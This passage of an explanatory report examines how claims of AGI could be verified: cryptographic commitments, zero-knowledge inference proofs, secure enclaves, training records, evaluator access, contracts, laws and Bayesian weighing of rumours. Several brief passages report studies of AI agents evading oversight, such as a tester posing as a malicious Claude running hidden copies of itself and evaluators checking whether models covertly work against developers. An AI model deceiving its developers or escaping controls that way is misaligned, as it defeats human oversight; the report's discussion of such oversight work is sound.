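Passing the trial would be strong evidence that a model outperforms people at the kinds of work tested. The organisers would have to add physical jobs if the laboratory's definition of AGI included them. They would also need a much longer trial to learn whether the model could do a job for a year, remembering what customers told it months earlier and correcting its own mistakes. No six-month trial could establish whether a model meets Demis Hassabis's standard of inventing a theory on the scale of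 general relativity.

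## Could cryptography or secure hardware replace trust?

METR had to leave most of its best evidence out of its report on Anthropic because Anthropic considered the details too sensitive to publish. Cryptographers have worked for decades on the similar problem of convincing someone that a statement about a secret is true without revealing the secret. Some of their methods now work on large language models, though they prove much narrower statements than "we have built AGI".

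### Fixing a result in advance

A cryptographic commitment is a short published code that fixes the content of a secret document. To make one, a laboratory computes

*c* = *H*(*m* || *r*)

Here *m* is the document, *r* is a long random number, and || joins them end to end. *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a code of 64 characters. The laboratory publishes *c* now, and *m* and *r* later.

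Suppose an unreleased model proves Goldbach's conjecture in March, and the laboratory wants three months to check the proof before publishing it. On 10 March it prints the code *c* in a newspaper rather than on its own website, where it could quietly change the date. On 10 June it publishes the proof and *r*. Anyone can then run the hash function on them and compare the result with *c*. If the laboratory had changed even a comma in the proof since March, the codes would not match.

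The random number keeps the document secret. Without it, if *m* were a short sentence such as "Goldbach's conjecture is false", a reader could discover it by hashing likely sentences until one matched. To cheat, the laboratory would need two different documents with the same code. The best general method for finding such a pair takes about 2^128 attempts, or roughly 10 billion years on a machine that makes 10^21 attempts a second.

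So the text existed by 10 March, and if a rival publishes a proof in April, the laboratory can show that it didn't copy the rival's proof. But the code doesn't show whether the AI or a staff mathematician wrote the proof, or whether the proof is correct. A laboratory can also make many commitments and reveal only the flattering ones. For example, it could commit to "the drug works" and "the drug fails" on the same day, then reveal whichever turned out to be true. It can't do this with a complete proof, because nobody can commit to a proof they don't have.

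Cryptographic commitments would have helped in the Navier–Stokes dispute. If OpenAI had published a hash of its prompt log every night, with each night's log including the previous hash, it could not have rewritten an old prompt without anyone noticing. Buckmaster would still have had to trust that OpenAI had logged every prompt.

### Proving that a model gave an answer

A laboratory can also commit to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine what the model does. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed that laboratories publish test scores together with a proof that a model with fixed, private weights achieved them. (A zkSNARK is a short proof that reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement.)

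For a single answer *y*, the statement to prove is *y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *s*). *W* stands for the weights, *x* for the prompt and *s* for the random seed that settles the model's choices between possible next words. *F* is the model's calculation. A typical system works like this:

1. The laboratory converts the model to whole-number arithmetic. Ordinary models use rounded decimals, and the rounding can differ from one run to the next.
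2. It publishes a commitment to the converted weights.
3. It runs the model on the prompt, records the intermediate values and commits to that record too.
4. It answers random checks on the record, which would almost certainly expose an error anywhere in the calculation.
5. Anyone can verify those answers using the commitment, the prompt and the model's reply, without seeing the weights.

The fourth step may sound like magic, but a trick that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s gives the idea. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose a laboratory claims that

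```
1 2     5 6     19 22
3 4  ×  7 8  =  43 51
```

A verifier picks a random column of numbers, say 1 and 10, and multiplies it by the second table and then by the first, which gives 239 and 543. Multiplying the same column by the claimed product gives 239 and 553, so the claimed product is wrong (its 51 should be 50). With large tables, this check takes far less work than redoing the multiplication. Modern systems apply related checks to the whole calculation, and zero-knowledge systems also mask the numbers so that the verifier learns nothing else about the weights.

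These proofs were impractical for large models until recently. The measurements below come from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system that Anthropic built. The hardware differs, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Proof system | Text covered | Proving time | Source |
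|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, under 1 billion parameters | DeepProve | 16 tokens | 526 seconds on 32 processor threads | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | zkLLM | One inference | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Sable | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU) | Solberg |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | FlashProve | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on one GPU, in batches of 24 | Solberg |

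Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof for a 4,096-token answer at 6.4 cents. At that rate, proofs for a test with 500 answers of that length would cost $32 and take one GPU about 13 hours. But about 20,000 proofs would leak the model's weights, so Solberg intends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only one token, the model's most likely next one. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. Proving is also slow. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts it at 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary system takes to read the same text. At FlashProve's speed, proving the 130 billion tokens behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result would take 1,000 GPUs almost two weeks. The real figure would probably be much higher, because an agent that works for days has to keep track of far more than 1,024 tokens.

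Song objects that these systems prove statements about a copy of the model converted to whole numbers, not the model that customers use. In FlashProve, the copy's most likely token differed from the original's in 7% to 9% of positions. That is a serious problem for customers who want to know what they are paying for. It matters less for a claim of AGI, because if the copy passes a sufficiently broad test, the laboratory has a system that can pass it.

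Song's alternative leaves the original model unchanged and checks random samples of its work. If a fraction *σ* of the work is bad, *k* samples catch it with probability 1 − (1 − *σ*)^*k*. With *σ* at one half, 20 samples miss it about once in a million times. But at the default settings, a company could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. That may be good enough to catch a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, but it would be useless for a mathematical proof, where a person might need to insert only one paragraph. Lowering the tolerance to a tenth would make the checks take about 6.6 times as much computation, and a person could still insert that paragraph undetected.

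Even a perfect proof doesn't show who wrote the prompt, whether the prompt contained a hint, or whether the model is large or clever. Song cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which most of an apparently huge model's weights have no real effect on its output. A dishonest laboratory that knew the questions could even commit to "weights" that just store the answers.

### Running a test in a secure enclave

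An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a sealed part of a computer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to see or change what happens inside. The chip can also sign an attestation, a statement identifying the program it loaded.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used enclaves to test a model without showing the model to the auditor or the test to the model's owner. The enclave starts from published software, creates an encryption key and signs an attestation. The owner and the auditor check the attestation, then encrypt the model and the test so that only the enclave can decrypt them. The enclave then runs the test and signs a statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log.

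If the company later serves the model from enclaves too, customers can check whether its hash matches the one in the log. With such a system, ARC Prize's readers could have seen immediately that the o3 on sale was not the preview that scored 87.5%.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype in Amazon's cloud, using a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Running it in the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same kind of processor without an enclave and $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. The prototype produced fewer than two tokens a second. Most of the extra cost came from not using a GPU, and newer GPUs have their own enclaves. Song cites measurements on Nvidia's H100 in which the enclave reduced speed by only 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and 15.4% with a single request.

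Getting two organisations to agree on what to run can take longer than the computation itself. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot by OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). They used GPT-2 and five rows of public data as stand-ins for real secrets. The process took 28 minutes, but the computation took only 71 seconds. The participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on the code, even though they were all on the same call.

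In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot that used real secrets. The evaluators were the Singapore AI Safety Institute and AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators could not see the weights of Google's Gemini model and Google could not see their questions. Google could not see the model's answers either, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. In principle, an evaluator who uses such a system can safely reuse the same secret questions next year.

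The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that Google already sold, so it did not show that a laboratory would do the same with its most valuable secret. The pilot also ran in Google's own cloud, and outsiders who distrust Google would want another company to host the test.

Outsiders would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks on earlier enclaves, including some that exploited information leaking from the chip and others that manipulated its memory. A laboratory that keeps the computer in its own building and stands to gain billions of dollars from a good score is about the worst attacker an enclave could face. Repeating the test on chips from several manufacturers would make a forged score harder to produce, but it would also make the weights easier to steal, because a flaw in any one chip could expose them.

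Model size is another obstacle. The largest models need several GPUs, but in 2025 Schnabl and colleagues wrote that GPU enclaves could not yet span several. Trask and colleagues warned that in a cluster of enclaves, the timing of messages between GPUs might leak information about the model.

### Keeping a record of training

Buckmaster wanted to know whether OpenAI had trained its model on his drafts, but a signed test score doesn't show what a model was trained on.

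*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that a developer save copies of the weights throughout training, along with the data used between them. A verifier can load one copy, repeat the next stretch of training and see whether the result matches the next copy. The aim is for forging a record to take at least as much computation as honest training.

GPUs add small random errors, so even an honest rerun won't exactly match the original. The verifier has to allow a margin, and a forger can try to hide changes within it. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) found that formally proving the scheme secure would require solving open problems in the theory of machine learning.

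*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) combines several checks. The verifier confirms that the training record ends in the model's actual weights, then repeats selected segments of the training, some of them chosen at random. Random checks often miss small changes. If a laboratory tampered with 10 of 1,000 segments and the verifier repeated 50 at random, she would have about a 40% chance of picking at least one altered segment. She would also need 5% of the original training's computing power, which could cost tens of millions of dollars for a frontier model.

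*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests making the developer commit to the training data and settings at the start, before it knows what the verifier will check. This doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model produces its own training data as it goes, and laboratories now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The developer could instead hash each batch as soon as the model produces it. That would prevent the developer from rewriting the record later, but a person could still have written some of the supposed model outputs.

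Zero-knowledge methods could check training without exposing the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) puts the time to prove a 512-token challenge at 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion, though some of the underlying costs were interpolated. Verification takes less than half a second. But a frontier model trains on trillions of tokens, so a proof about 512 of them can't establish its full training history.

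With a complete, committed record, an auditor could at least search the training data for Buckmaster's drafts. She could easily find an exact copy, but a paraphrase would be hard to find. She might find nothing if an older model had processed the drafts and the new model had been trained on the older model's answers.

### Combining the tools

Suppose a laboratory claims that its unreleased model can do most office work, and an evaluator wants to test it on 500 jobs that would each take a professional a day. They could proceed as follows.

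1. They agree on the harness, the computing budget and the pass mark. The evaluator registers the test in a public log, with a date by which she must publish the score.
2. The laboratory publishes a commitment to the weights and the harness.
3. Only then does the evaluator choose the final questions, publish a commitment to them and send them, encrypted, to the enclave.
4. The enclave checks that the weights and harness match the laboratory's commitment, then runs the test without an internet connection.
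5. The enclave signs hashes of the weights, harness, questions and answers. Judges mark the answers, and the evaluator publishes the score with the signed statement.
6. The evaluator picks 30 answers at random, and the laboratory supplies zero-knowledge proofs for them.

The last step guards against a broken enclave. If the laboratory had forged 50 of the 500 answers, the evaluator would have about a 96% chance of picking at least one of them. The enclave would have to run the whole-number version of the model. With current methods, the proofs might be practical only for fairly short answers.

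The enclave has no internet connection, because a "search tool" could really be a mathematician typing replies. This makes it difficult for anyone to secretly help the model during the run, but the harness could still contain expert notes on likely questions. The evaluator therefore has to read the harness's code, since a hash shows only that nobody has changed it. If the jobs require the internet, the enclave can record everything that comes in, but it can't determine whether a person wrote it.

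Once the laboratory has committed to the weights, it can't train the model on the questions, but it could have done so earlier if it had already seen them. OpenAI, for example, could have trained on the FrontierMath problems it had access to. The evaluator can reduce this risk by writing new questions after the commitment, or by drawing them by public lottery from a much larger pool. Suppose a tenth of the pool has leaked, and the model gets all of the leaked questions right but only 40% of the others. Its expected score would be 46%, only six points higher than without the leak.

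The laboratory can't swap in a different model during the test unless it breaks the enclave. But the test doesn't show that the same model produced an earlier announced result. OpenAI switched to a further-trained version partway through its Navier–Stokes effort, so it would have needed to make a separate cryptographic commitment to each version at the time it was used. Committing afterwards would not be enough, because a later model could have learned the published proof.

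Cryptography does least to prevent selective publication. A laboratory could test its model 20 times with fresh questions and publish only the best score. If the model's true success rate were 50%, the best of 20 scores would average about 54% on tests of 500 independent questions and about 59% on tests of 100. The public log helps because a registered test with no score by the deadline would look suspicious. But the laboratory could hire another evaluator who doesn't register tests, so readers should ignore any score from a test that wasn't registered in the log before it began.

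## Who has a right to check before release?

Almost nobody outside a laboratory can insist on seeing an unreleased model. Signed test scores and secure enclaves help only if the laboratory agrees to use them. For six months, however, one contract provided for outside experts to check a claim of AGI, and the two companies that signed it stood to gain or lose billions of dollars.

### The AGI clause

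Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its technology, except for AGI. According to The Decoder, OpenAI could cut off Microsoft's access if OpenAI's board determined that the company had reached AGI. The public could not read the 36-page contract until it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes the contract's definition of AGI, which is almost identical to the one in OpenAI's Charter.

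OpenAI would therefore have judged its own claim by a vague standard, with a strong financial reason to approve it. Nolan (2025) explains in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* that Microsoft reportedly worried OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely based on one high-performing model.

When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, the companies added a test called "Sufficient AGI", which required OpenAI's board to determine that its systems could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to. The Information reported on documents that put the total at about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* pointed out that OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

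To pass this test, OpenAI had to show that its systems could earn $100 billion in profit, using a method Microsoft approved. It didn't have to earn the money, though people often summarise the test as "AGI means $100 billion in profit". Microsoft's approval gave somebody other than OpenAI a say for the first time. It was still a strange test of intelligence, because profits depend on prices and competitors as well as on ability. A narrow system that was very good at selling advertisements might have passed, and a general system might have failed if rivals could copy it cheaply.

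Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay out after disasters such as hurricanes. After a 2008 hurricane, a reinsurer and its bondholders spent five years in court over what their bond covered. Such bonds now tend to use triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Buyers of experimental drugs tie payments to approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. No measuring instrument or agency could settle whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

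On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft that requires an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. If the panel confirmed the declaration, Microsoft would lose its roughly 20% share of OpenAI's revenue, or $10 billion a year if that revenue were $50 billion. It would also lose its right to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which covers models meant only for internal use and would otherwise last until 2030. Finally, Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, including the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through the Azure cloud. It could still use OpenAI's models and products through 2032.

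This was an improvement because OpenAI would gain if the panel confirmed its claim and Microsoft would gain if it didn't, so each had a reason to expose the other's weak arguments. But OpenAI didn't name the panel's members in its announcement or explain who would choose them. It also didn't specify what standard they would apply, whether they could use the model themselves, how long they would have, or whether they would publish their reasons, so the review could have been thorough or cursory.

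The panel also had no role until OpenAI declared AGI, so it would never have met if OpenAI had built an AGI without declaring it. Late in 2025, Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI", according to Reuters, but there is no sign that this remark started the process.

On 27 February 2026, the day it announced new funding and partners, OpenAI published a joint statement with Microsoft (OpenAI, 2026). The companies said that their contract's definition of AGI, and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it, were unchanged.

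OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms two months later. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison took the wording about progress to mean the AGI clause was dead. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm that follows the company, read it the same way, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* called the wording an apparent reference to the clause.

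They are probably right. The clause mattered because AGI would end the payments and Microsoft's exclusive rights, and under the new terms it could no longer end either. Brockman's September remark that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract also supports this reading. But the April announcement didn't mention the panel or Microsoft's research rights, which the October agreement had also tied to AGI, so outsiders can't rule out that part of the contract still depends on AGI.

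Reuters cites a report by The Information that part of Amazon's investment in OpenAI could also depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI. If so, it is unclear how the companies would decide whether OpenAI had achieved AGI.

OpenAI will also judge for itself whether it has met its goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reports that Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, plan to "define what that means" when the time comes.

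### Who gets invited in

Government institutes were among the first outsiders to test unreleased models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* describes the company's agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) as voluntary. OpenAI has also let other organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4.

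Officials can bring security clearances and classified knowledge that private evaluators lack. But under a voluntary agreement they see only what a laboratory offers, so AISI would have no contractual way to demand a model that OpenAI hadn't told it about. The institutes also work mainly on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so they might test an AGI thoroughly without checking whether it can do ordinary work such as bookkeeping.

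In May 2026, METR published a report on what AI agents could get away with inside the companies that built them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their reasoning. Wiblin, who interviewed METR's researchers, calls it the first systematic study of newly trained models before outsiders know they exist. One tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic pretending to be a malicious Claude trying to run copies of itself without getting caught.

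The study showed that four competing companies could give the same outsiders access to their unreleased models. However, METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence could be published.

METR had already worked with evidence it couldn't publish. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's February risk report. The review relied substantially on internal test results, monitoring and a staff survey. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to keep that evidence out of the report.

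On 12 September, Amodei pledged to bring evaluators into Anthropic with the same access as employees, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic announced access for the evaluator METR on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have. They can publish without prior approval, although Anthropic can redact some customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

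UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access at Anthropic. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. METR was the only evaluator at the top level, and it is allowed to say publicly what kinds of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removals.

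If an Anthropic model could do most office work, METR would therefore have a good chance of noticing and could tell the public. It might still have to leave out much of the evidence, as it did in its November assessment of AI research at Anthropic. That assessment took 11 weeks, so METR must have started it before the October announcement, and the new terms may not have applied to it.

Anthropic compared the independent researchers to the examiners whom regulators station permanently at large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that large banks get teams of rotating examiners with decades of established procedure. He thought six people reading every risk review and incident report would spend most of their time just keeping up. He is right about a full audit,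 but confirming one claim about one model is a much smaller job.

Anthropic had earlier named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and that the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. This is a good point, because Accenture could lose far more than an evaluation fee if it embarrassed Anthropic. Accenture evidently didn't have METR's level of access by mid-October, and it is unclear whether its evaluators had started work.

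OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table draws on thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, from which OpenAI can redact confidential information but not conclusions it merely dislikes |
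| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Terms not described |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Findings, but no results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

None of the four will assess whether OpenAI has a generally capable model. They might find out by accident, but the terms would make it hard for them to tell anyone. Transluce can't share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a model had done most of her colleagues' jobs for a month, and OpenAI refused to attest to that, Apollo could disclose the refusal but not what the engineer had said.

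Thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they break Altman's promise. The pilots are short, the evaluators can't read staff Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the agreements as a retreat. OpenAI said it had fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, evaluators will learn less if employees think they could be fired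 for answering honestly.

The White House accord of 29 September falls short of what Altman promised. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary agreement, which encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". It does not specify who pays, what the auditors can see or whom they report to. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that money is the problem, "as always".

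OpenAI presents its four agreements as part of its commitments under the accord. Of the arrangements announced that autumn, only METR's at Anthropic had clearly begun. The Geek, a Russian technology site, reported in November that Apollo's four-month project at OpenAI had no known start date. Transluce's first assessment is due to last only six weeks, and a longer one is planned for early 2027. It is unclear whether Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI had appointed auditors under the accord.

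### What the law requires

A legal duty still binds a company that changes its mind. But most of the new AI laws are about danger, and a laboratory could obey all of them without telling the public that it had built an AGI.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to covering the period before release. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and places its strictest requirements on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those internal risks, normally every three months. By 1 December, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model had apparently been in use for 91 days without a confirmed release, so a summary would normally have been due in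 that time.

The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A company whose AGI excelled at office work might conclude that this risk was low and report only that. Officials who read the summary might not learn how well the model did such work, and the public couldn't read the summary because the law exempts it from public records requests. The company has to publish a report on the model itself only when it makes the model available to others.

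Laboratories must also report critical safety incidents to the same office, usually within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. From 2027 the office will publish yearly summaries without identifying the companies.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that knew its internal model was extremely dangerous could break the law by telling the public it was safe. Falsely claiming to have AGI probably wouldn't break this rule unless the claim also misled people about that risk.

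New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text closely follows California's law, so it should cover models that a company uses only internally. Large developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office could learn about a dangerous model much sooner than its California counterpart, but neither law sets a deadline for reporting a sudden jump in ability that hasn't led to an incident.

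Illinois requires outside audits. An auditor can compare a company's conduct with its safety plan and ask for records the company wouldn't volunteer. If she found that staff had been using a powerful model for months without the promised tests, she would have strong evidence that the model existed, though she wouldn't know whether it was AGI. What the public learned would depend on how much of her report was released.

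The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will, which can be long before release. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints.

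But the Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market. Its recitals exclude a model that its developer uses purely for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A laboratory that kept an AGI for research and never sold it would have a good argument that it had no obligations to the Commission. That argument would be much weaker if the same model also answered European customers' questions behind the scenes.

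OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Act's voluntary code of practice. Signatories agree to send the Commission's AI Office a safety report before they put a model with systemic risk on the market, and to use independent evaluators in most cases. The public gets at most a summary of the report. The code doesn't require the Commission's approval for a release.

A lawsuit can force a company to disclose more than it does in routine reports. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case proceeds, his lawyers can demand internal documents and question staff under oath. Bonta and his counterpart in Delaware had already secured safety commitments from OpenAI when it restructured in 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that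 campaigns over the restructuring, says these commitments cover decisions about how to test and supervise unreleased models.

The Federal Trade Commission has also opened an investigation of AI laboratories. But courts and investigators usually work slowly. The public waited almost seven years to read the 2019 contract with Microsoft, and by then its AGI clause had ended or was about to end.

### What investors are entitled to know

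American securities law forbids both listed companies and private companies that sell shares from making materially false or misleading statements to investors. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is listed, and Reuters reports that OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public.

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an uncertain event, courts weigh both its probability and its size. Suppose a company is worth $840 billion, and its executives think there is a 5% chance that a new internal model is an AGI that would add $1 trillion to its value. The expected gain is $50 billion, or about 6% of the company's value, so investors would want to know about the model.

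A listed company can generally keep an important fact from investors unless a specific rule requires disclosure or silence would make its other statements misleading. No rule requires it to announce that a research project has succeeded. But it couldn't falsely deny having the model, and it could get into legal trouble if it bought back its own shares cheaply while hiding the news.

Companies have to disclose more when they go public. If OpenAI's prospectus contained a material falsehood, investors could sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Its lawyers would probably remove a statement such as "we have achieved AGI" unless the company had evidence for it. A claim about AGI in a prospectus would therefore deserve more weight than one made at a press briefing. Regulators would review the prospectus, but they wouldn't test the model.

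Vague claims are also hard to challenge. Courts often dismiss general optimism as puffery, reasoning that no reasonable investor relies on it. "Welcome to the AGI era" would be much harder to prove false than "our model outperformed accountants on 80% of these tasks".

### Should more outsiders get access?

Microsoft's experience is a good argument for stronger rights. It had invested some $13 billion in OpenAI and had a contract that entitled it to technical information, but Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, reportedly complained for weeks that OpenAI wasn't meeting its obligations. According to The Decoder, OpenAI shared information selectively, which made it hard for Microsoft's teams to understand techniques such as chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem step by step. A small non-profit that depends on an invitation is unlikely to do better.

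However, laboratories have serious reasons to limit access. Anyone who stole an AGI's weights could run it without the laboratory's safeguards, and each additional person with access is someone a spy could bribe or trick. Laboratories also have trade secrets to protect. METR already works inside Anthropic and has agreed to assess models at OpenAI, a direct competitor. An evaluator could reveal a useful idea just by asking one company a question that occurred to her at the other. Accounting firms handle this by assigning separate teams to rival clients, but METR may not have enough people to do that easily.

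The theft argument is strongest against handing over the weights, which outsiders rarely need. An evaluator can test whether a model is general by sending it tasks and reading the answers while the weights stay on the laboratory's computers. She needs the prompts and logs to find out how the model produced a proof. Those could reveal research plans, but they wouldn't let a thief run the model.

Confirming an AGI claim could itself be dangerous. If METR announced that Anthropic had an AGI, competitors and foreign governments would know that AGI was possible and might take more risks to catch up. This is a reason to let a government check the claim privately first. But officials may want to keep the model secret for their own advantage, and the public would then have to trust both the company and the state.

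Legislators could require access only when a company claims to have reached AGI, whether to investors, officials or the public. The company might then have 30 days to let an approved group test the model on unseen tasks and publish a verdict. This group would resemble the panel of October 2025, but its rules and members would be public. The weakness is that companies would avoid making a formal claim, as OpenAI did when it launched Astra.

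A trigger based on computing power or months of internal use would be harder to avoid and would cover laboratories that make no claim. It would also include many ordinary models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, so evaluators could spend most of their time on models nobody thinks are AGI.

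## What separates a real breakthrough from a rumour?

Most outsiders will never test an unreleased model or read a laboratory's logs, so they have to judge a claim of AGI from whatever becomes public. At first, that may be a single anonymous report, but a forecaster can still work out how much it should change her mind.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

She starts with a prior, the probability she gave the claim before seeing the new evidence. She then estimates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule combines the two:

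posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability.

Suppose a laboratory is rumoured to have an unreleased model that can solve famous open problems in mathematics by itself. A forecaster starts by giving the rumour a 2% chance of being true (all numbers in this example are invented), and then three things happen.

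1. A newspaper quotes an unnamed employee who says the model exists. She thinks such a story would appear 30% of the time if the claim were true and 5% of the time if it were false, so the ratio is 6.
2. A second newspaper runs the story after speaking to the same employee. Its reporter may have confirmed that the employee really works there, but has learned nothing else about the model. She uses a ratio of 1.2.
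3. The laboratory publishes a proof of a famous conjecture, and the proof passes Lean. She had put the chance of this happening within three months at 60% if the claim were true and 1.2% if it were false, since a staff mathematician might have written the proof. The ratio is 50.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.020 | 2% |
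| Anonymous report | 6 | 0.122 | 11% |
| Second story, same source | 1.2 | 0.147 | 13% |
| Proof that outsiders can check | 50 | 7.35 | 88% |

If she had treated the second story as independent and used a ratio of 6 again, she would have reached 42% instead of 13%. If five newspapers had all interviewed the same employee, the same mistake would have taken her to 99% without her seeing any mathematics. She can avoid this by counting sources instead of stories, as readers of the Q* coverage in 2023 needed to do. Even two sources may not be independent if both heard the same exaggerated account.

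The last ratio depends heavily on the 1.2% chance she gives to seeing such a proof without such a model. If she raised it to 6%, the ratio would fall to 10 and her final answer to 60%. If three months pass without a proof, she should lower her estimate that the claim is true from 13% to just under 6%, because by her own numbers that outcome is only 0.4 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

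The hardest part is usually estimating how often the evidence turns up when the claim is false. Someone who posts every month that a laboratory has AGI will also post it in the month when it is true, so the post has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind. Readers also tend to see only the rumours that spread, and exciting rumours spread whether or not they are true.

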